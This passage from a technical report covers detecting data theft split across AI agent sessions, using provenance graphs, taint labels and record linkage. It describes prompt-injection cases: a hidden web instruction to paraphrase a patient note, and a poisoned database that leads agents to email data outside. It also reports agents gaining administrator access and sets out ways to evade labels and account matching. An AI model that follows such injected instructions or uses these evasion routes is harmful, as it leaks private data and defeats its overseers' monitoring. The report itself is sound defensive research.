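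Souza and colleagues designed their example around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, simulations score the possible settings and an agent chooses one based partly on its earlier choices, so one bad decision can affect every later layer. If a decision looks wrong, an engineer can trace backward to the prompt, the response and the sensor readings, then forward to the layers that relied on it. The preliminary evaluation shows that the graph can be used to answer such questions in a workflow that imitates the planned one, but it does not measure how often the answers are complete or correct.

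When a plan is divided across sessions, someone also has to join the graphs from those sessions. *AgentTrails* (2026) notes that PROV-AGENT produces one graph per run, and presents a tool that rebuilds provenance from raw logs and aligns several runs in a joint graph. A company that wants to link runs through shared files also needs every run to use the same identifier for the same version of a file. Otherwise, a file that session 1 wrote and session 2 read will appear as two unrelated entities.

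*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes these cross-session connections in its graph format, Agent-BOM, which has separate relations for delegating a task, sending a message and sharing memory. An auditor picks a suspicious node, traces backward to its source and forward to its effects, and then checks whether the path broke a rule. The researchers tested the format on four constructed attack scenarios. In one, harmful text written into an agent's memory during one session took effect in a later session.

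An agent can also act in ways that its own software doesn't record. If it writes and runs a script, the transcript shows the command but perhaps not the files that the script opened. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects provenance in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' file requests. When a tracked process writes a file, the system marks the file with something like a taint label. Any process that later reads the file is added to the graph, even if an unrelated program started it. In a controlled test, Agent-Warden found a chain between processes that was missing from the application's own trace. It slowed the tested workloads by 0.2 to 3.5 percent. It follows ordinary files on a machine with an uncompromised kernel, so it would lose track of a note in an outside ticket system.

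*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a workflow with dozens of calls, several sub-agents and thousands of retrieved documents creates a provenance graph that takes a lot of computation to search while the agents wait. It suggests keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. That would save space, but a divided plan consists largely of steps that look low-risk. In the example, the company might keep full details of the upload but only a summary of the reformatting, and so lose the connection between the two files. A short record of every read and write would be more useful than a full record of a few sessions. Searching large graphs may also become easier. *Minos* (2026) uses language-model agents for backward tracing and reports better reconstructions than earlier methods in 14 attack scenarios.

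The records also need protection from the agents they describe. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on the subject and found little reporting of records that reveal tampering, and no benchmark that tests the complete provenance chain. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals its records cryptographically so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, but this cannot recover events that the system never logged.

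### When nobody recorded the transfer

Sometimes an investigator has the files but no record of which agent copied what from whom. Yu and Cui studied this problem in *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), using coding agents that revise their own programs and borrow functions from one another. They planted an unsafe change that let certain requests skip a confirmation step, let the change spread, and then hid the transfer records.

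The method takes the matching function from another agent's archive, inserts it into the unsafe program and runs the result on a fixed set of inputs. If the program behaves as before on all of them, the other agent is a possible source. The method chooses the earliest good match and repeats the search from there. Across 158 queries, it identified the exact agent and version, or correctly found no outside source, 96.8 percent of the time. A single search that compared every archived version reached only 77.2 percent, because it often stopped at an agent that had merely passed the code on. Comparing the text of the programs reached 20.9 percent.

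Blaming the first agent to show the unsafe behaviour was right in only 42.4 percent of cases, because another agent could develop the same fault independently. The main result probably overstates how well the method works, because Yu and Cui refined it on the same histories. The method also needs archived, runnable code. Ordinary files, such as a customer list, have no behaviour to test, so there is no good substitute for logging when they are read and written.

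### Four provenance standards compared

W3C's model can describe almost anything, while other provenance standards serve narrower purposes. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of companies, has standards for describing datasets, which the Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* summarises in eight areas. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for recording the history of images, video and other media. Software developers use signed attestations, in formats such as in-toto and SLSA, to state how they built a program.

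| Standard | What it records | What it lacks for linking agents |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Which activity used or produced an entity, and who was responsible | Built-in signatures, and a shared way to name the same file in two systems |
| Data Provenance Standards | A dataset's source, lineage, legal rights, privacy needs, age, type, intended use and restrictions | The individual sessions that read or changed the data |
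| C2PA | A signed history of a media file, including editing tools and source files | Reads that produce no new file, and the delegation chain; anyone can also strip the history from a copy |
| Signed software attestations | A hash of the finished software, with the build process and its inputs | Activity outside the build, such as uploads and shared notes |

Software attestations identify files by their hashes, which are especially useful for linking. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so two organisations can recognise the same file even if each gave it a different name. But the hash changes when the contents change. The hash of customers.csv would link sessions 1 and 2, and the hash of customers-clean.csv would link sessions 2 and 3, but connecting the two pairs requires a record that session 2 read the first file and wrote the second.

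A company could therefore combine the standards, using W3C's relations for the graph, hashes to identify file versions, and a signature on each record. It could also use the Data & Trust Alliance's restrictions field to record that the customer table must not leave the company, so an investigator could tell that the upload broke a rule.

### Why a complete graph does not show intent

Even if the company recorded every read, write and upload, the graph would look the same had a manager approved sending the customer list to a mailing contractor and three employees each done part of the job. Li and colleagues make the same point about an agent that deletes a file. A log of system events can be identical whether the user asked for the deletion or a malicious document misled the agent.

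W3C's vocabulary includes a *plan*, an entity representing the steps an agent intends to take toward a goal. But a plan appears in the graph only if someone records it, and someone stealing data has good reason not to. Some researchers propose recording the agent's reasoning as well. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that investigators cannot in general reconstruct reasoning faithfully from the recorded state of the computation, so the system must record the reasoning as it happens. *Agent libOS* (2026), by contrast, limits its causal links to structural relations between records and makes no claim about why the model acted.

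Captured reasoning would help most when the agent knew the purpose of its work, but an agent carrying out one part of a divided plan may not know the plan's purpose. The sub-agent in session 2 would have recorded that its goal was to tidy up a file, whether or not the user of account B knew about the upload.

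## Following sensitive data from agent to agent with taint labels

An agent can help steal customer data without detecting the theft, so the company in the four-session example needs a check that doesn't rely on agents to detect it. The company can give the data a *taint label*, such as "customer data", which software attaches to the data and copies to whatever a program computes from it. A provenance graph may contain the same information, but someone has to search it. A taint label stays with the file, so software can check it at the upload, before the file leaves.

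### Sources, propagation and sinks

*Dynamic taint analysis* tracks such labels while a program runs. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2010) describes three choices the designer must make: which inputs receive a label (the *sources*), how labels spread as the program computes, and where the program checks them (the *sinks*). Under a typical spreading rule, the sum of two numbers carries a label if either number does.

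Two kinds of error can follow. *Over-tainting* means labelling a value that does not derive from a source, and *under-tainting* means failing to label one that does. Even a four-line program can cause under-tainting:

```
x = read_input()
if x == 1:
    y = 1
z = 42
```

The program never copies x into y, but anyone who sees it set y to 1 can work out that x was 1. Information that passes through a program's branches in this way is called an *implicit flow*. A tracker that monitors a single run cannot detect it reliably, because it has no record of what the program would have done with a different input.

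Over-tainting builds up because simple rules add labels and never remove them. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of XORing a value with itself, which always returns zero. The zero reveals nothing about the value, but a simple rule still labels the zero. As a program runs, more of its data carries labels, and each label becomes less informative.

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010), an early system, showed that taint tracking could have low enough overhead for everyday use. It modified Android to label private data such as locations and contacts. The labels followed the data through variables inside an app, messages between apps, and files. When an app sent labelled data over the network, TaintDroid recorded the labels, the app and the destination. It slowed a processor-heavy test by 14 percent and used about 4.4 percent more memory.

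In 30 popular apps, TaintDroid flagged 105 transmissions of private data. Enck and colleagues judged 37 clearly legitimate and the other 68, from 20 apps, potential misuse. To save memory, the system kept one label for each array (a list of values), so a single private item caused it to label the whole list. It also did not track implicit flows.

### What label a model's output should carry

TaintDroid could see which values went into each operation. A language model reads its whole context before it writes, and nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a given sentence. The conservative rule is therefore to give the output every label in the context:

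label(output) = label(x₁) ∪ label(x₂) ∪ … ∪ label(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are all the items in the context, including instructions, files and earlier tool results. If the shared folder stores a label with each file, the rule gives these results for the four sessions:

| Session | What enters the agent's context | Label on what the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer table | Customer data |
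| 2 | customers.csv | Customer data |
| 3 | customers-clean.csv | Customer data |
| 4 | price-list.pdf | None |

The upload in session 3 is a sink. When the agent requests the upload, the company's software finds the label and can block the request, even though account C is new and has never accessed the customer table.

Suppose the agent in session 4 had loaded the whole folder into its context to find the price list. The rule would label its price summary "customer data", although the summary contains only prices. The user of account D could then no longer send it to a customer. If the agent saved the summary in the folder, the label would spread to the next agent that read the summary. An overseer who used labels to link sessions would also link session 4 to the theft, which is the false merge described at the start.

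A label's wording also affects how well it links sessions. In a company with a sales team, hundreds of harmless sessions may carry the label "customer data". A label that also names the export, such as "customer data, exported by session 1", would appear only on the sessions that handled that copy.

Finer tracking would reduce over-tainting, but it is hard when a model rewrites text. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page with a hidden instruction to reword a confidential patient note in "polished analyst language" and put it into a research memo. The memo reveals the patient's diagnosis and treatment without repeating a sentence of the note, so a search for copied text finds nothing. Comparing meanings might find the connection, but it might also flag a harmless memo about the same disease.

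NeuroTaint audits an agent's logs after a run. It looks first for copied text, then for similar meaning. If it finds neither, it prompts a model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same tool call if the source had contained something neutral. In a benchmark of 400 scenarios, 200 of which contained a real flow, NeuroTaint found 187 of the flows and raised 16 false alarms. Most of the misses involved repeated paraphrase or delayed reuse from memory, and most of the false alarms came from outputs on the same topic as the source.

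Those 16 false alarms are 8 percent of the harmless scenarios. At that rate, if only one flow in 100 were harmful, about nine alarms in ten would be false. The rate may be lower in ordinary work, because Cai and colleagues included some harmless cases meant to be difficult.

*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affect each tool call and keeps only the labels of those inputs. On an agent running Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow in 3.9 percent of episodes. That miss rate may be acceptable for an assistant that would otherwise be unusable, but a controller with many accounts can keep trying until one flow goes undetected.

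### FIDES and the cost in lost tasks

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, avoid much of the problem by keeping labelled data out of the main model's context. FIDES, the system they designed at Microsoft, uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label shows whether the data came from a trusted source. When an output draws on two documents, only people allowed to read both may read the output. Ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call, so an attacker who manipulates the model cannot switch off the check.

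When a tool returns data that would restrict the context further, FIDES stores the data under a variable name and shows the main model only the name. In session 2, the main model could pass the customer file's variable name to a second model, which has no tools. The second model would reformat the contents, and FIDES would store the result under a new name with the original label. The main model could then save the result without reading it. If the main model needs a fact about hidden data to choose its next step, FIDES can limit the second model's answer to yes or no, which leaves little room for an attacker's instructions.

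Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Its attacks are *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in data the agent will read. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. Hiding data in variables reduced this to 21. Some attacks still succeeded because the model could choose to open the variables. With the label checks switched on, none succeeded. However, the researchers gave an untrusted label to every field that the benchmark's attackers target. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company would have to label its own data without knowing where an attack will come from.

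The checks also blocked legitimate work. With no attack under way, the agents completed these percentages of their tasks:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

On average, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84 to 42 percent, and FIDES raised it to 50. On travel tasks, FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent with checks, because the policy allowed many of those tasks even without FIDES and GPT-4o often made mistakes with the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points. Some failures were intentional, such as those on several banking tasks that ask the agent to read a file and follow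 the instructions in it, which is the behavior that prompt injections exploit.

FIDES protects users from outsiders and assumes that the user's own instructions are trustworthy. In the four-session example, the user of account C may be the thief. An integrity check alone would allow the upload because the user asked for it. To stop the upload, the company also needs the confidentiality check, which compares the recipient with the list of permitted readers.

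### CaMeL and the labels lost between agents

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work more strictly. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads untrusted data but has no tools. A separate program, the interpreter, carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks the security policy before every tool call.

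Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that this protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. They asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One sub-agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator pasted that sub-agent's summary into its instructions to a second sub-agent, which handled notifications. The second sub-agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the email. Each agent followed its own rules, but the orchestrator lost the record that the text was untrusted when it turned the text into an instruction.

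Multi-CaMeL gives each call between agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. That output must travel through the data channel, where it keeps its labels and the receiving agent's planning model cannot read it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The 12.9 percent comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any protection, 1.5 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, the two strongest models, although the researchers warn that attacks tailored to a model might succeed more often.

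*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL maintained comparable task performance on the original benchmark. On AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator delegates professional tasks to four sub-agents, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL, which adds protection between agents, lowered it by another 3.2 points on average but by less than one point for the strongest models. A company that has already accepted CaMeL's effect on performance therefore gives up little more by adding this protection.

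All these tests ran without policies on where data may go, so they show how well the design stops outsiders from hijacking agents, but not how often it would stop a user from sending customer data outside. Multi-CaMeL also covers only agents that call one another, which excludes the agents of accounts A, B and C.

### Labels in shared folders and memory

When agents communicate through stored files or notes, the store has to keep each label and return it with the data. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of a run. The customer file labelled in session 1 would therefore be unlabelled in session 2, unless the folder supplied its own label. MemLineage attaches the label to the stored entry, so the label persists across sessions.

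NeuroTaint also saves labels between sessions, but according to *MemLineage* it does not protect them cryptographically, so anyone who can write to the store can change them. For example, the OpenAI agents that gained administrator access to the package repository in June 2026 could probably have altered any labels kept there.

Other designs differ in what they label. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each item in an agent's memory separately, so one sensitive item does not restrict everything else from the same session. It keeps memory private by default and never shares highly sensitive items between agents automatically. *SafeFlow* (2026) uses a small, fixed set of labels for a whole team of agents, covering sources such as reading credentials and sinks such as sending data outside. It rejects any output it doesn't recognise, which is safer than letting it pass unlabelled but probably interrupts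 more work.

*SPA* (2026) keeps labels from one user request to the next and also covers some implicit flows. Suppose an agent plans to send a message only if a certain company appears in the customer table. The message might contain no customer data, but its arrival would reveal that the company is a customer. SPA gives every step that depends on such a condition the label of the data in the condition, so the software would treat the message as confidential. FIDES does not prevent this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee but concluded it would forbid too much ordinary work.

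### Missed flows and spreading labels

How the agents are arranged affects how far labels spread. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of 20 tool calls divided among five agents, using the conservative rule and never removing a label. They measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, sending everything through an orchestrator raised this share by about 5 percentage points compared with letting the agents communicate directly, because the orchestrator picked up the labels of whatever it passed on.

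Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents each reduced the spread. But more agents meant more connections to monitor, and no arrangement stopped the spread completely. The simulation contained no language models, so the size of these effects in real systems is uncertain.

Separate contexts therefore help an overseer who uses labels, although they made an attack hard to see in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, where the monitor read one transcript at a time. Each sub-agent's output carries only the labels of the few items it read, so the evidence is more precise. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) deliberately uses this by having a sub-agent read the sensitive data in isolation, so the main agent takes on the label only if it inspects the result. Unlike the second model in FIDES, the sub-agent can still use tools, within the limits set by what it has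 read.

A company sometimes also has to remove labels, or *declassify* data, such as when a manager needs to publish the number of customers in each region. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses "soft" labels that estimate how much an output reveals about the labelled data. A regional count would score low and a reformatted customer table high, so the company could release the first and block the second. A thief could still extract the table in many small pieces. A record of earlier disclosures would help against this, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) cites a system, GAAP, that keeps one across tasks. If the thief split the work among several accounts, the record would have to cover all of them together.

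The choice between over-tainting and under-tainting depends on how the company uses the labels. The AgentDojo results suggest that over-tainting soon makes agents useless if every label can block an action. If most labels are only logged, an unnecessary label means an investigator has to look at one more session, but a missing label may hide the connection between the export and the upload. A company could reasonably log labels by the conservative rule, use finer tracking to decide which sessions to examine first, and block actions only at a few sinks such as outside uploads.

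### When data leaves the instrumented system

A label lasts only as long as the software handling the data preserves it. If the user of account B had copied the customer file to a personal laptop and reformatted it there, the new file would have returned to the shared folder without a label. An agent could also remove the label by posting the data on a public website for another agent to read. Costa and colleagues treat results from the public web as untrusted but public, so the second agent's copy would have no confidentiality label.

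The company can sometimes recognise data that has lost its label. NeuroTaint adds a unique string to source data and searches for it in later tool calls. Similarly, the company could add an invented customer to each export of its table and record which session received which name. The extra row would probably survive simple reformatting, so the company could identify the export even if the file turned up on an outsider's computer. The method fails if the thief removes the row or takes only a summary that lists no individual customers.

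## Scoring whether two accounts have the same controller

Suppose the user of account C received the customer file on a memory stick. The records would contain no identifier, file or taint label linking account C to account B. An overseer might still notice that the two accounts connect from the same part of the internet, or that their agents receive identically worded prompts. Either similarity could be a coincidence, but several together may be hard to dismiss as one. *Record linkage* is a statistical method that adds up such evidence to estimate the chance that two records belong to the same person.

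Binette and Steorts (2020) describe in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* how Howard Newcombe and colleagues used a computer in 1959 to match 34,138 Canadian birth records with 114,471 marriage records. The records had no shared identifying number, some ages were missing, and a family could appear as Ayad in one file and Ayot in the other. By weighing names, initials and birthplaces together, the program found about 98.3 percent of the true matches, and about 0.7 percent of its links were wrong. Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* gave the method its mathematical foundation ten years later.

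### The score for accounts B and C

The Fellegi-Sunter method compares two records field by field. For each field it needs two probabilities:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees if the two accounts have the same controller.
- *u* is the chance that it agrees if they have different controllers.

The ratio m/u shows how strongly an agreement points to a common controller. If the field differs, the ratio is (1 − m)/(1 − u) instead. The *match weight* is the logarithm of this *likelihood ratio*, usually to base 2:

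agreement: log₂(m / u)

disagreement: log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

Match weights are base-2 logarithms of likelihood ratios, so the weights for different fields add up, and each extra point doubles the odds of a common controller. A field missing from either record gets a weight of zero.

Suppose accounts B and C have separate subscriptions with a model provider, which compares four fields. The network block is a range of neighbouring internet addresses. The prompt template is the fixed wording around each request. "Model and style" covers which model the account uses and how its output reads. The payment token is a code that stands for a payment card. With invented but plausible probabilities, the score looks like this:

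| Field | m | u | B and C | Likelihood ratio | Match weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network block | 0.6 | 0.01 | Agree | 60 | +5.9 |
| Prompt template | 0.7 | 0.002 | Agree | 350 | +8.5 |
| Model and style | 0.95 | 0.5 | Agree | 1.9 | +0.9 |
| Payment token | 0.2 | 0.00001 | Differ | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| All four | | | | about 32,000 | +15.0 |

The different payment tokens barely lower the score, because a controller with several accounts usually pays for them with different cards. If the tokens had matched, that field alone would have had a ratio of 20,000.

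The observed pattern is about 32,000 times likelier if B and C have the same controller than if they don't. To get the probability of a common controller, the provider also has to know how common such pairs are:

- If 1 pair in 10 million has a common controller, the odds are 32,000 × 1/10,000,000 ≈ 0.0032, a probability of about 0.3 percent.
- In a preselected group where 1 pair in 1,000 does, the odds are 32,000 × 1/999 ≈ 32, a probability of about 97 percent.

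A provider with 100,000 accounts has about 5 billion pairs of accounts. If 1 in 10 million pairs has a common controller, there are about 500 such pairs, and a single controller with 32 accounts would produce nearly all of them. About 160 of the 500 would show the same pattern as B and C, but so would about 50,000 unrelated pairs. A score of 15 is therefore weak evidence if the provider found the pair by searching all accounts, and strong evidence if it already had separate reasons to suspect both accounts.

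### Two thresholds with human review between them

Fellegi and Sunter's rule links a pair that scores above an upper threshold and treats a pair that scores below a lower one as unrelated. Pairs in between are "possible links", which people examine. The overseer sets the thresholds by choosing what share of unrelated pairs it will tolerate linking and what share of pairs that share a controller it will tolerate dismissing.

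This table applies one choice of thresholds to the provider's 5 billion pairs. It leaves out model and style, which adds little.

| Fields that agree | Pairs with the same controller | Unrelated pairs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, template and payment | 42 | 1 | Link |
| Template and payment | 28 | 99 | Review |
| Network and payment | 18 | 499 | Review |
| Network and template (as in B and C) | 168 | 100,000 | Treat as unrelated |
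| One field or none | 244 | about 5 billion | Treat as unrelated |

Reviewers would examine 644 pairs, 46 of them true. The provider would still miss 412 of the 500 true pairs. Moving the lower threshold down by one row could recover another 168 true pairs, but reviewers would have to examine 100,000 more pairs.

Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same comparisons and the same two error rates leaves fewer pairs for review than theirs. Their rule ranks the patterns by likelihood ratio, as the table does. Linking from the top gains the most true pairs for each false link, and dismissing from the bottom loses the fewest true pairs for each unrelated pair removed. A rule that linked a lower pattern in place of a higher one would reach its limit on false links sooner and leave more pairs undecided.

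The proof assumes that m and u are correct. It also does not account for how rare true pairs are, because its two error rates are calculated separately, one among unrelated pairs and the other among true pairs. A rule can therefore be optimal in this sense even if most of its links are false.

An overseer who intends to suspend accounts also needs the probability. Binette and Steorts describe Benjamin Tepping's 1968 proposal to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose wrongly suspending an account is 50 times as bad as missing a connection. The provider should then suspend only if the probability of a common controller exceeds 50/51, or about 98 percent. Even in the preselected group, B and C fall just short at 97 percent, so a person should review them before any suspension.

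In practice, people have often set thresholds by inspection. Statisticians who matched the 1990 US census against a follow-up survey chose theirs by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs, according to Binette and Steorts, partly because the calculated error rates were unreliable on real data. *Overview of Record Linkage and Current Research Directions* (Winkler, 2006) reports that the matching method still cut the clerical effort for that census from an estimated 3,000 people over three months to 200 people over six weeks. The census office could send someone to the address in doubtful cases, whereas a provider's reviewers would have to read the transcripts or ask the account holders to prove who they are.

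### Comparing only plausible pairs

Nearly all of the 5 billion comparisons would be wasted. *Blocking* avoids most of them by comparing only records that agree on a chosen field. If the provider compares only accounts with the same prompt template, about 10 million pairs remain, but it misses the 30 percent of true pairs whose templates differ. A second pass could compare accounts in the same network block. If the two fields vary independently, the two passes together would miss about 12 percent of the true pairs and require about 60 million comparisons.

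Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. Splink, free software from the UK Ministry of Justice, uses the Fellegi-Sunter model and can link a million records on a laptop in about a minute, according to MoJ Analytical Services' *Fast, accurate and scalable probabilistic data linkage*. For most providers, deciding which matches to accept will be harder than comparing the accounts.

Blocking reduces the number of pairs to score but adds no evidence. Among the 10 million pairs with matching templates, about 350 have a common controller, or 1 in 29,000. That is far higher than 1 in 10 million, but it already reflects the template match, so the provider can't count the match again in the score. The other three fields give a ratio of only 91, so the probability that B and C have the same controller is again about 0.3 percent. To reach 97 percent, the provider must select the group with information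 that the score doesn't use, such as a victim's report that names several accounts.

A controller can also evade comparison by varying the blocking field. If the controller knows that the provider compares only accounts in the same network block, they can use a different block for each account so that the provider never compares them.

### Estimating m and u without labelled pairs

The u values are fairly easy to estimate. Almost any two accounts picked at random are unrelated, so the share of random pairs that agree on a field is very close to u. Estimating m is harder because the provider knows of few pairs that share a controller. It could measure m on groups of accounts it has already banned, but these may come from the more careless controllers. Fellegi and Sunter warn that weights from one set of records carry over to another only if the process that generates the records is unchanged.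 A controller who rebuilds a network after a ban has probably changed that process.

Winkler (2000), in *Using the EM Algorithm for Weight Computation in the Fellegi-Sunter Model*, describes a way to estimate m and u together without any labelled pairs. The procedure, called *expectation-maximisation*, has four steps:

1. Guess m and u for each field, and the share of pairs that have a common controller.
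2. Use these guesses to calculate, for every pair, the probability of a common controller.
3. Recalculate m for each field as the share of pairs that agree, counting each pair in proportion to its probability of a common controller. Recalculate u in the same way, using the probability of different controllers. The average probability becomes the new share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

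For example, suppose there are only two pairs, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and only the first pair agrees on its template. The new m for templates is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, and the new u is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125. The method works because true pairs tend to agree on several fields at once, while coincidental agreements are scattered across pairs. Different first guesses can lead to different answers, so Winkler advises trying several and keeping the answer that fits the data best.

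The procedure also needs enough true pairs to learn from. In the later overview, Winkler says they should make up more than 5 percent of the pairs, but they make up only 0.1 percent of the preselected group, so the provider would need a much narrower selection. Because the procedure sorts pairs into two classes without labeled examples, it might separate pairs that use the same popular agent product from all the others. Winkler suggests adding a small number of hand-checked pairs from the review region, which would help the provider notice such a mistake.

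### Rare and common values

The probability that two accounts with different controllers share a prompt template, u, is much higher for common templates than for rare ones, so using a single u for all templates misses large differences between them. Similarly, two records with the surname Zabrinsky are more likely to belong to one person than two with the surname Smith. MoJ Analytical Services' *Term-Frequency Adjustments* explains that u changes between common and rare values, while m, the probability that two records of the same person agree, stays roughly the same.

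If a fraction f of all accounts uses a particular template, the likelihood ratio for two accounts that share it is roughly m/f. Suppose 5 percent of accounts use the template that B and C share, perhaps because it comes from a popular guide. The ratio for that field falls from 350 to 14, and the probability in the preselected group drops from 97 to 56 percent. If B and C are the only two of the 100,000 accounts that use it, the ratio rises to 35,000. Even among all 5 billion pairs, the probability would be about 24 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

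Rarity also depends on which records are being compared. Winkler notes that Martinez is a relatively rare name in Minneapolis but a common one in Los Angeles. Similarly, if the preselected accounts all belong to employees who connect through one office gateway, they all agree on the network block. That agreement carries no weight, and the probability that B and C have the same controller falls from 97 to about 35 percent. The provider therefore has to recalculate u for each group it examines.

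### What changes with AI agents

Writing style can help identify a person, but an agent's style mostly identifies its model. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) trained classifiers to tell which of 14 leading models was acting from what it did on web pages, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of up to 96 percent. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) sets traps that make an attacking agent write text, such as a service ticket that must be at least 80 characters long and can't be posted twice. The prose alone is usually enough to tell one model version from another, but neither method shows who is running the agent.

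Such recognisable style makes m high, but u is high too, because unrelated people use the same models. If half of all unrelated pairs agree on model and style, an agreement adds less than one point. Agreement on a model that few customers use would be better evidence. A difference proves little, since a controller can run B on one model and C on another. The formula would still subtract 3.3 points for it, because it uses an m of 0.95, which is only right if controllers rarely switch models.

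A popular tool causes a larger error, because adding match weights assumes that the fields agree or differ independently, both among accounts with the same controller and among unrelated accounts. An agent product may come with its own prompt template and default model, and send all its traffic from its maker's servers. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) fingerprints web agents by their traffic timing, network protocols and browser behaviour, and two accounts that use the same tool could match on all of these at once.

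Suppose unrelated accounts share a template only when they use the same product, which also fixes the network block and the model. The chance that an unrelated pair agrees on all three fields is then 0.002, rather than the 0.00001 calculated by treating the fields as independent (0.01 × 0.002 × 0.5). If the chance of agreement stays the same for pairs with the same controller, the likelihood ratio for B and C falls from 32,000 to about 160. In the preselected group, the probability that B and C have the same controller drops from 97 to 14 percent.

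Fellegi and Sunter believed that the method would withstand such dependence if the records contained enough identifying information. Binette and Steorts describe a later test that broadly supports this. Allowing for dependence improved the matching when the fields distinguished people poorly, but made little difference when they distinguished people well. The fields will often distinguish agent accounts poorly. One remedy is to count template, network block and model as a single field. Fingerprinting also helps, because once the provider knows which product two accounts use, it can ignore the product's defaults and compare what the users have changed.

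Unlike the married couples in Newcombe's records, controllers may deliberately disguise themselves to avoid a match. Alibaba disguised the connections and payments of its fraudulent accounts, and a careful controller could also write a new template for each account, though this would take more money and effort. Such disguises lower m. If the provider keeps its old values and B and C agree only on model and style, their likelihood ratio is about 0.18, which counts as evidence against a common controller. It would be safer to treat a difference in any easily changed field as missing information, with a weight of zero, although more unrelated pairs would then reach the reviewers.

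A controller can also copy another user's template so that suspicion falls on that user. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) tests a way for owners to mark their agents by planting a pattern in the agents' choices, which a verifier can later find in the logs. The verifier still identified the right owner after the logs were altered in several ways, if it could combine enough steps. Severe corruption removed the evidence, and when sessions were reused, forged logs also passed as the owner's. Attackers have little reason to mark their own agents, so the method mainly helps honest owners recognise theirs.

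### False merges through chains of links

Scores apply to pairs, but an overseer usually wants to identify the whole set of accounts behind a campaign. If A and B have the same controller, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. The simplest way to form groups is therefore to put all accounts connected by a chain of links into one group, called a *connected component*.

A single wrong link can then merge two large groups under one supposed controller. Suppose two unrelated controllers have 50 accounts each, which makes 2,500 pairs between them. If the provider wrongly links one unrelated pair in 1,000, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong link between the groups is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 percent. Accounts that serve several parties are especially likely to merge unrelated groups. For example, the reseller's Claude account could be genuinely connected to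 each of the reseller's customers, and a chain of links through it would join them all.

A program matching two census files can reject a second match for the same person, because each person should appear at most once in each file. Account matching lacks this safeguard. A controller may have any number of accounts, so in principle a program can't reject a group of matched accounts for being too large.

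*Correlation clustering*, which Binette and Steorts also review, takes missing links into account. It looks for the grouping with the most links inside groups plus the most non-links between them. Imagine two sets of three accounts, with every pair inside each set linked and a single link between the sets:

| Grouping | Links inside groups | Non-links between groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of six | 7 | 0 | 7 |
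| Two groups of three | 6 | 8 | 14 |

A connected component would contain all six accounts, whereas correlation clustering keeps the sets apart. Finding the best grouping takes too long for large numbers of accounts, so programs use approximations, and monitors that cluster live requests have to make similar compromises. The method also depends on informative non-links. If a controller has made 50 accounts look different, most pairs of those accounts will appear as non-links, and the method may split them up. A reviewer should therefore see which links hold a group together, and treat a group that depends on one account or one field as provisional.

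### Linking accounts by what people write

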